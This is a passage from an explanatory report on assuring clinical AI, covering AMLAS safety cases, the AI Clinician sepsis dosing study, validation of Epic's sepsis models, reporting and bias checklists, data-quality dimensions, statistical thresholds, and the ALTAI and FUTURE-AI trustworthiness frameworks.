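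5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment. Engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, test the combination in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. A hospital might let an eye disease program advise clinicians for six months while they continue to make every diagnosis themselves.

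Much of the difficulty is in stage 2. A doctor who reads X-rays uses a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, and Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from the model and the explicit requirements they can test. Jacobs and Wallach examined this step from concept to measure, and here a mistake in it could injure a patient.

Stage 3 can reveal problems that a good test score hides. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A written requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed this before anyone trained the model. They also report a study in which one model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who had resolved their disagreements than when they came from a majority vote of three. A model's measured error rate therefore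 depends partly on how people decided the right answers.

AMLAS covers only the model and takes the system's safety requirements as an input, so its top claim rests on an explicit assumption that those requirements are correct. Developers who discover a new way for the model to fail must report it to the people analysing the whole system, but a hazard that nobody has thought of will have no requirement and no test. The guidance also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, whereas the most detailed medical application involves a different type of model.

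### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for intensive care patients with sepsis. Researchers at Imperial College London built it as a proof of concept. They trained it on data from 17,083 patients in Boston intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of each drug. It uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. In the original version, the reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

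In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to this program. Doctors don't agree on the ideal treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to test dangerous doses without patients. The team therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that seemed plainly hazardous, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

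| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous decision | Possible harm | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Organ failure and death from untreated low blood pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Organ failure, bleeding, stroke | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
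| C | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | A patient who probably lacks fluid goes untreated | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid (over 240 mL an hour) | Fluid build-up and organ failure | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The safety requirement in each scenario was to avoid the hazardous decision. To test this, Festor and colleagues compared the program's recommendations with what clinicians had done for the same patients. They repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressure limits because there is no exact agreement on where "low" and "high" begin. The original program made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which had few patients, the difference was not statistically significant.

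The team then changed the reward. Every recorded decision that matched one of the scenarios now cost 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error to be just large enough to change the program's behaviour, and they retrained the model. These are the totals over 984,269 decision points:

| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
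| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

(The clinicians' figures for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, not 21,489. The article does not explain the difference, which could be a slip or could come from decisions that fit two scenarios.)

The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that had gone untreated. Its estimated value, the total reward expected from following its advice, was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that they made the model safer without seriously harming its performance. The drop from 99.5 to 90 is hard to interpret because the new reward includes penalties that the old one did not. All three values are also estimates from old records, since no patient was treated on the model's advice.

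The retraining removed only 1,150 of the original program's 20,079 hazardous recommendations. Because nearly 19,000 remained, the case for the retrained program's safety depends on the comparison with clinicians.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. If doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, either intensive care in Boston was very poor or many of those decisions were reasonable. Festor and colleagues found that the "unsafe" decisions in scenario A tended to involve less severely ill patients, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Others, such as patients with a certain type of brain haemorrhage, may have needed unusually high blood pressure. The count of hazardous decisions therefore has doubtful construct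 validity as a measure of danger.

The four scenarios also leave out hazards that the team knew about, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes another, which is harder to find in a database. Electronic records do not capture all fluid loss, so a program may advise more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

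Festor and colleagues did not carry out AMLAS's data management stage or its deployment tests, and they call their approach necessary but not sufficient. A complete safety case would also have to consider the doctor who receives the advice. That a doctor will reject a dangerous dose is a sub-claim, and it needs evidence like any other. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, provide some evidence from a different sepsis program, whose advice was better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the program. They corrected a lot of bad advice,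 which supports oversight as a safeguard, but they still missed the best treatment in more than four decisions out of ten.

### From safety to ethics

A tool can be safe and still be unfair, or take decisions away from patients. Porter and colleagues extend the assurance case to such problems by replacing "acceptably safe" in the top claim with "ethically acceptable". By their definition, which draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a tool is ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable, because almost any decision will draw some objection.

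The sub-claims come from the four principles of bioethics. Three of the sub-claims are that the tool brings real benefits to identified groups, that it causes no unjustified harm, and that it does not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy. Whoever makes the case has to state what kind of benefit each one is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the people concerned, and then monitor it over time. They treat harms similarly, with severity in place of importance. The autonomy claim covers, among other things, informed consent, manipulation, and whether people can stop the system when it goes wrong. Transparency supports the whole argument by providing the information people need to judge it.

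Justice sits above the other three, directly under the top claim. Its claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot taxi service, but it applies equally to the sepsis alarm. Suppose that the alarm catches 85% of sepsis cases overall but hardly any in pregnant women, for whom it also often gives false alarms. It would pass the 80% item, but pregnant women would risk needless antibiotics for almost no benefit. Under the justice argument, no group may bear only risk, so the hospital would have to improve the alarm for pregnant women, compensate them in some way, or not use it on them. The hospital would also have to check that the alarm does not entrench existing inequalities.

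Specialists and the affected groups, or their representatives, then discuss what remains. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to measure the importance of a benefit, or what level of psychological harm or lost privacy is tolerable. This branch of the argument therefore ends in an agreement rather than a checkable item, and two panels could reach different agreements about the same alarm. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues have begun to try the pattern on Dora, a telemedicine system that talks to patients.

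The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues puts ethics and engineering into one structure. The ethics argument is at the top, with an argument about the safety of the whole system below it. Below that are arguments about individual models, which follow AMLAS when a model has a specific purpose. A reader can then trace a concern about harm down to a limit on dose changes, and from there to a penalty in a model's training.

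The middle level deals with problems that no test of a model would find. Habli and colleagues describe how nurses in intensive care are supposed to wait for a written prescription before starting an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start at once, with the prescription to follow. An AI system that requires an electronic prescription could delay treatment even if every dose it recommends is correct.

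The BIG argument also covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. These cases mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons. Habli and colleagues consider that work essential but incomplete, because the safety of a model in a hospital also depends on what people there use it for. The safety of each answer from a medical chatbot is a further problem, and doctors write separate criteria for it.

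### An argument compared with a checklist

Porter and colleagues warn against using their pattern as a checklist "to be worked through uncritically". With a checklist, the developers might only have to confirm that they tested the alarm on patients from another hospital and attach the report. In an assurance case, they also have to write down why good results at that hospital are a reason to expect good results at this one. If nurses there take vital signs every hour and nurses here take them every four hours, the developers have to explain why that difference doesn't matter, and they may be unable to do so.

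Structured arguments are harder to check than checklists, because two assessors may well disagree on whether a paragraph of reasoning is convincing. The evidence at the bottom of an assurance case meets the working test of checkability better than the strategies and justifications in the middle. A checklist leaves out those strategies and justifications, so the assessor either supplies them without stating them or, more likely, doesn't supply them at all.

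In practice the two overlap. AMLAS contains many requirements that developers "shall" meet, and a team could fill in the argument patterns as mechanically as a form.

### Objections and replies

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they have a motive to look for evidence that it is safe and to stop once they have enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. The official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork. The AI Clinician study has a milder version of the problem because its authors include developers of the program and two people who helped write AMLAS, although they are frank about the study's limits.

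One reply is independence, which AMLAS requires for verification, with more of it for more critical models. Another is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as the authors find possible defeaters and rule them out. A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. Take the claim that the retrained AI Clinician is safer than human doctors because it makes fewer hazardous decisions:

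- New records from another hospital might show it making more hazardous decisions than the doctors there. This would attack the claim.
- Patients near the end of life may have inflated the doctors' count. This attacks the evidence.
- Many of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may have been right for those patients, in which case making fewer of them isn't safer. This attacks the inference, and better counting would not remove it.

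Festor and colleagues raise the second and third defeaters but cannot rule them out with the data they have. A case built around defeaters would show both as open, and a hospital could decide whether to wait for an answer. The method still depends on someone thinking of the defeater, so an outside critic is more useful than another company engineer.

The same weakness affects the list of hazards, since an argument that covers every identified hazard supports little if the list is short. GSN allows authors to attach a separate confidence argument to such a point. Here it would cover who drew up the list, how, and who reviewed it. A reader can then see how thorough the search was, but not which hazards it missed.

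A more practical objection is the work needed to write all the evidence and have someone else review it critically. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence for a single machine learning component. Supporters answer that patterns are reusable and that the amount of detail should depend on the risk, so a program that schedules appointments needs far less than one that recommends vasopressors. This is sensible but does not help a small hospital that has no safety engineer to judge the case it receives.

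It is also unclear how much the effort improves safety. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing these methods, acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work well as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because the approach seems reasonable.

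## Breaking down validity: data, accuracy and benefit to patients

Any safety case for the sepsis alarm will contain a claim that the alarm recognises sepsis, and that claim must be broken down too. Medical device regulators have a standard way to do this. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, divides the evaluation of medical software into three parts in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017).

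| Part | What the manufacturer has to show | Example for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to the medical condition, on grounds that clinicians accept | Low blood pressure, a fast pulse and certain blood results do go with sepsis |
| Analytical validation | The software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output | The same patient record always produces the same score |
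| Clinical validation | Using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care | On these wards, the alarm picks out patients with sepsis in time to treat them |

A manufacturer can often support the first part with clinical guidelines or published studies, but new combinations of data need more evidence. The copy of the document on the website of the FDA, the American regulator, gives the example of software that combines mood or pollen count with blood pressure to detect that someone's health is getting worse. Evidence for the second part comes mostly from ordinary software testing. The third part requires data on the intended patients, or a good argument that data on other patients apply to them.

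These principles are for regulators to adopt and have no legal force of their own. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew the guidance through which it had adopted them, as the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports. European Commission guidance still draws on the three-part split, and a draft on diagnostic tests from IMDRF (2026) has three matching parts under slightly different names.

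A manufacturer who lacks evidence for one part of validity can change the software or narrow its intended use. In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) examined a program for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The developers wanted it to detect the disease early, but it only sorted photographs of the retina into normal and diseased, and the auditors warned that this does not amount to early detection. The developers could test the program on early cases or drop the word "early". Either step could make the claim match the evidence, so a tool can become valid without changes to the software.

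### A model that failed the third part

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The signs of sepsis are well established, and nothing in the studies below suggests that the software miscalculated its scores. The model's problems appeared when outsiders compared the scores with what happened to patients.

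Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). A patient who set off the alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

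Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic's developers defined it by treatment and care, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The researchers used criteria from American public health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later analysis, which used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

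It is debatable which part the model failed. The poor results at Michigan are a failure of clinical validation. But if the output tracked doctors' suspicions rather than the disease, the association between output and condition was doubtful from the start. The model that used cost as a proxy for need had the same fault. An assessor who ticks the first part because "these signs indicate sepsis" will miss this fault, since it is in the training target.

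### What later studies found

Those results are for the first version. In 2022, Epic released a second, which uses a different type of algorithm that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

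| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site; the old version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, so the objection about doctors' suspicions applies much less to it. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

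The second row poses a problem for anyone who writes items, because a score of 14 in Michigan is equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. An item such as "the alarm sounds at a score of 25" would therefore set a different requirement for each hospital. The last row concerns patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using these patients' scores, and Wong and colleagues left them out, so the 60% refers only to the remaining cases.

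Results also depend on whether one evaluates a model per hospital stay or per hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 stays near Boston, using the version of the model without local tuning. They first took one score per stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

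The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. The count per stay makes the model look better because patients without sepsis often left within five hours, which gave it little time to raise a false alarm about them. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts.

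The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently during 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition used in American hospital quality reports, and 0.85 with one used for public health surveillance. Studies that use Sepsis-3 can still measure organ damage differently. Wong and colleagues used a full score based on laboratory values, while Tuttle and colleagues used a quick bedside version. The sepsis item in the first section named Sepsis-3 to fix the definition, but it would have to name the score too.

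That item also required a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 25%. Dutta and colleagues' model had a PPV of 11% at a cut-off where it caught 82% of cases, so a hospital that insisted on both invented figures would have to reject it.

Some sepsis models vary less between hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* that Duke University's Sepsis Watch had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four new sites. Epic told Vaidya's publication that it already advises customers to validate and customise such models locally.

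### Benefit to patients

None of these three studies of the second version measured whether the alarm saved lives. In two of them, the alarm ran silently, so it could not have changed anyone's care.

IMDRF's third part does not strictly require such evidence. It defines a clinically meaningful output by its positive impact on health, but it counts a diagnosis or a prediction of risk as a relevant outcome, and its suggested measures include sensitivity and PPV. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) is stricter. It treats tests on stored data as an earlier phase, algorithmic validation, and requires a clinical study with a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint for clinical validation. The term "clinically validated" in a tool's brochure could therefore have either meaning.

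Under ITU's meaning, an item for the sepsis alarm might be:

> In a controlled study, did fewer patients with sepsis die in hospital on wards with the alarm than on similar wards without it?

This question is easy to understand, but a single hospital can hardly answer it. In Wong and colleagues' data, roughly 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. If the alarm lowered that to 8%, a study would need about 3,200 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The hospital in the running example has 600 cases a year, so it would need more than ten years, or longer still if it assigned whole wards, rather than individual patients, to the two groups.

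Hospitals therefore have to pool their patients or use a measure that is quicker to collect, such as the time until the first antibiotic. The quicker measure is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for the benefit to patients, because an alarm that led staff to give everybody antibiotics would also shorten that time.

### What to report and what to distrust

Most assessors never test a tool themselves and rely on published studies. Two checklists for studies of prediction models turn the parts of validity into items they can check. TRIPOD+AI, published by Gary Collins and colleagues in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper should report. PROBAST+AI, published by Karel Moons and colleagues in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its results. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering patients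 and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Readers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or choose "no information".

The difference is easiest to see side by side. The items below are paraphrases.

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI: does the paper state this? | PROBAST+AI: was it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Where the data came from and how well they represent the intended patients | Were the data source and the choice of patients appropriate? |
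| Predictors | What the predictors are, and how and when staff measured them | Will staff have all of them at the moment they use the tool? |
| Outcome | How the researchers defined and assessed it | Does its definition leave out the predictors? |
| Sample size | How the researchers arrived at it and why it is enough | Did enough patients have the outcome? |

The first Epic model illustrates the outcome row. Wong and colleagues note that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. The usual method of finding Sepsis-3 cases in records also uses antibiotic orders, because they show that a doctor suspected infection. The predictor is therefore part of the outcome the model is meant to predict. A paper that lists antibiotics among the predictors satisfies TRIPOD+AI, but a reader using PROBAST+AI should answer "no" and distrust the results.

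Reporting is still useful. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and reported the share of sepsis cases they excluded at each site. Without those figures, a hospital could not know that the Michigan results leave out nearly a third of the cases there.

Neither checklist sets a minimum accuracy. A well-reported study with a low risk of bias can show that a model is useless, and that finding is valuable to a hospital. A study that reports a good AUROC but gets "no" or "no information" on half the questions is more dangerous. PROBAST+AI also relies on words like "appropriate" and "enough", so applying it requires knowledge of both statistics and the disease.

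### Data quality in the METRIC framework

PROBAST+AI has a few questions about data, while the METRIC framework, which researchers at Germany's national metrology institute published in 2024, is entirely about data. The researchers reviewed the literature on data quality and sorted what they found into 15 dimensions, grouped into five clusters.

| Cluster | Dimensions | A question for the sepsis alarm |
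|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Device error, human error, completeness, credibility of the source | How often do nurses copy the previous breathing rate instead of counting? |
| Timeliness | Timeliness | Do the records predate the hospital's current sepsis protocol? |
| Representativeness | Variety, depth of data, balance between outcomes | Are there enough pregnant women and enough cases of sepsis? |
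| Informativeness | Understandability, redundancy, informative missing values, importance of features | Does the absence of a blood test itself reveal what the doctor thought? |
| Consistency | Consistency with rules, logical consistency, consistency of distributions | Does any patient have a discharge date before the admission date? |

These example questions show how much the dimensions differ as criteria. A computer can find impossible dates in seconds, and no one will dispute the result. But whether the data have enough variety depends on which patients the hospital treats, so the same data set can be good for one hospital and poor for another.

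Missing values are the least obvious entry. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so the existence of a result carries information, whatever its value. Dutta and colleagues' study gives an idea of the size of this effect. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. An item on completeness that only counts empty cells would not reveal this, and filling the cells with average values would hide it.

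METRIC identifies what developers should check but sets no thresholds, so a hospital that wants to know whether the data are "complete enough" has to choose its own.

### Thresholds and uncertainty

Once there is a number, the item needs a rule for chance. Suppose the alarm detects 42 of 50 cases of sepsis. That is 84%, which looks like a pass for "sensitivity of at least 80%". But another 50 patients would have given a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. One common method is Wilson's, where p is the observed proportion, n the number of cases and z = 1.96:

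Interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Cases detected | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| 420 of 500 | 84% | 80.5% to 87% |

Only the second result supports the claim that true sensitivity is at least 80%. Given the first result, the alarm could still miss more than a quarter of cases.

An item can handle this in at least two ways. It can require only the observed figure to reach 80%, which puts the risk of a small study on patients, because an alarm with a true sensitivity of 75% will pass a test on 50 cases about 26% of the time. It can instead require the lower end of the interval to reach 80%. That alarm will then almost never pass, but the risk moves to the manufacturer, because an alarm must detect 46 of the 50 cases to pass, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% will do so only 11% of the time.

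Testing on more cases helps both sides. Under the strict rule, the 85% alarm needs roughly 470 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of passing, and the example hospital would take more than nine months to collect them. The strict rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to pay for larger studies, while the lenient rule makes a weak tool more likely to pass if it is tested on few patients.

Small subgroups cause the same problem. Only six people in Oala and colleagues' retinopathy test had lived with diabetes for 30 years or more, and the program made no mistakes on them. Six correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy of 61%. The auditors' software compared error rates between groups without allowing for chance, and it flagged this group as a case of bias because its error rate differed so much from the largest group's.

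A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the hospital has misclassified its sepsis cases, a sample of 5,000 cases will give a narrow interval around the wrong figure.

### Who sets the 80%

Published studies use different figures. Wong and colleagues compared hospitals at a sensitivity of 60%, while Dutta and colleagues set a target of at least 80% in advance. Tuttle and colleagues explain that Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system.

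Sometimes the developer sets the acceptable range. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for companies that cannot afford an ethics department. The company's own data science team defines the range before it builds the model and later judges whether the model falls within it. Writing the range down early is a safeguard because nobody can then loosen it to match a disappointing result, but the team that sets it still wants the model to pass.

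IMDRF's remedy is independent review by someone who had no significant part in development and has nothing to gain. Such review becomes more important as the stakes rise, so it matters more for software that "drives" the treatment of a critical condition than for software that only "informs" it. A sepsis alarm could plausibly fit either category, and the manufacturer writes the description that determines which one applies.

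An independent reviewer can check whether the alarm reaches 80%, but can't decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to get there. The manufacturer knows what trade-offs the model allows, but the clinicians on the wards and their patients bear the consequences, which is a good reason to let them choose. They need to see the trade-offs before choosing, and someone then has to test the chosen figure on new patients. If the same data are used for choosing and testing, they may pick a figure that the tool has already reached.

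### How evaluation frameworks cover validity and ethics

López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, examined how well existing frameworks handle these issues. They searched six databases up to February 2026 and a register of reporting guidelines, and narrowed 3,363 records down to 46 frameworks, which include TRIPOD+AI but not PROBAST+AI or METRIC. They then rated the rigour of 44 of the frameworks. They rated a framework "complete" if it requires validation on independent external data and covers study design, "partial" if it requires only the external validation, and "inadequate" if it accepts tests on the developer's own data.

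In the review's table, validation is rated complete for five of the 44 frameworks (11.4%), partial for five and inadequate for three, while the other 31 have no rating. These counts don't support the claim in the abstract that most frameworks relied on partial validation. Many of the 31 were written for other purposes, including AI4People's ethical principles, a manual on writing prompts for public health work, and a survey of dental schools' rules on generative AI. TRIPOD+AI itself has no rating. The 11.4% therefore shows how seldom these documents demand thorough validation, but it is poor evidence that the other 39 recommend bad methods.

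More worryingly, only two of the 46 frameworks had themselves been tested empirically, for example by checking whether different users reach the same scores.

The reviewers also scored each framework against ten ethical principles from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. They marked each principle as covered directly, indirectly or not at all.

| Principle | Score across frameworks |
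|---|---|
| Awareness and education | 71.1% |
| Transparency and explainability | 70% |
| Proportionality and safety | 63.3% |
| Adaptive governance with many stakeholders | 33.3% |
| Human oversight | 24.4% |

Frameworks that scored well on ethics did not tend to score well on validity. AI4People scored at least 80% on ethics but has no entry for validation. A 2016 set of guidelines for predictive models in biomedical research was one of the five "complete" frameworks but scored below 10% on ethics. No framework met the reviewers' full criteria for all three of validation, performance and clinical use.

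The low score for human oversight matters for validity as well as ethics, because an alarm only helps a patient if a nurse or doctor responds to it sensibly. Indirect mentions seem to have earned partial credit, so at most about a quarter of the frameworks could have addressed oversight directly. A hospital that adopts any of the other frameworks will have to write its own items on who may silence the sepsis alarm and what happens when a doctor disagrees with it.

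## Breaking down trustworthiness: ALTAI, FUTURE-AI and the CHAI checklists

Trustworthiness includes questions such as who may silence a sepsis alarm and what happens when a doctor disagrees with it. No single test covers so broad a goal, so expert groups have written long lists of criteria. Three of the best known are ALTAI, by an expert group that the European Commission set up; FUTURE-AI, by an international consortium of researchers; and the checklists of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American consortium of academic medical centres, technology companies and federal agencies.

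| | Top level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | 7 requirements | Headings, such as "accuracy" | Self-assessment questions |
| FUTURE-AI | 6 principles and a general category | 30 recommendations | Practical steps with examples |
| CHAI | 5 areas | Considerations | Yes/no questions, 178 of them before a pilot |

The groups use different words for similar levels. ALTAI's "requirements" are principles in the sense used so far, and CHAI's "evaluation criteria" are items.

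### ALTAI: seven requirements for any kind of AI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) covers AI in general, with nothing specific to medicine. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The other six cover technical robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness (which includes diversity and non-discrimination), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. Each requirement has its own headings, under which an organisation answers questions about its own system. Technical robustness and safety, for instance, has four headings: resilience to attack; general safety; accuracy; and reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility.

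In the online version of ALTAI, some questions only collect a description of the system, some lead to recommendations based on the answers, and some ask the organisation to rate itself. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, only the user sees the results. This confidentiality makes it easier to admit a weakness, but a hospital that wants to buy a sepsis alarm sees only the answers that the developer chooses to share.

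Some questions in the group's 2019 draft were easy to satisfy. One was whether developers had considered telling users that a decision or advice came from an algorithm. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had considered this only briefly and decided against it.

The requirements come from ethics guidelines that the same group published in 2019. In *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020) use health as a test case for those guidelines and argue that the guidelines leave too much to local discretion to promote trustworthy AI around the world. ALTAI came out a few months later and is more specific, but each organisation still judges for itself whether its answers are good enough. Several teams have since tried ALTAI on real medical tools.

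### FUTURE-AI: six principles across the life cycle

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) is a guideline for healthcare that the *BMJ* published in 2025. It sorts earlier papers' requirements for trustworthy AI into six clusters, each named with one word chosen so that the initials spell "FUTURE".

| Principle | Demand | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The tool performs equally well for different groups of people | 3 |
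| Universality | It works outside the place where developers built it | 4 |
| Traceability | People document and monitor it throughout its life | 6 |
| Usability | Users can reach a clinical goal with it efficiently and safely | 5 |
| Robustness | It stays accurate when the input data vary | 3 |
| Explainability | It gives clinically meaningful information about its reasoning | 2 |
| General | Privacy, regulation, ethics and other matters that cut across the six | 7 |

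Fitting FUTURE-AI's principles to a catchy acronym left safety and privacy without headings of their own. Safety was in the cluster that became robustness, but the three robustness recommendations concern only variation in the data. The recommendation to check whether a tool harms patients is under usability. Privacy didn't fit under any of the acronym's six words, so it went into the general category.

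Below each recommendation are steps in the order in which a team would take them, through design, development, evaluation and deployment. Fairness shows how this works. During design, the team identifies possible sources of bias with patients and clinicians. During development, it collects information such as age, sex and ethnicity. During evaluation, it chooses a measure of fairness and tests the tool. One example of such a measure is the statistical parity difference, which should be between −0.1 and 0.1:

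−0.1 ≤ P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B) ≤ 0.1

If the sepsis alarm sounds for 12% of women and 15% of men, the difference is −0.03 and the alarm passes. This criterion is as precise as the sepsis item in the first section, but it is only an illustration. Lekadir and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of technique to developers, so two companies can follow the same recommendation with different measures and limits.

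The consortium also graded each recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for tools in clinical use. For tools in use, 26 of the 30 have the higher grade. For prototypes, the number is 12 in the paper's text but 13 in its table. A recommendation can have a higher grade than one it depends on. For tools in use, testing for bias is highly recommended, but collecting the personal information needed for the test is only recommended. A developer who never recorded patients' ethnicity cannot compare results by ethnicity, and the guideline allows for this by limiting the test to cases where the information exists.

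The recommendations are so general that individual professions still have to adapt them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* does this for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, by turning recommendations on logging, quality control and training into duties for them.

### The CHAI checklist and its codes

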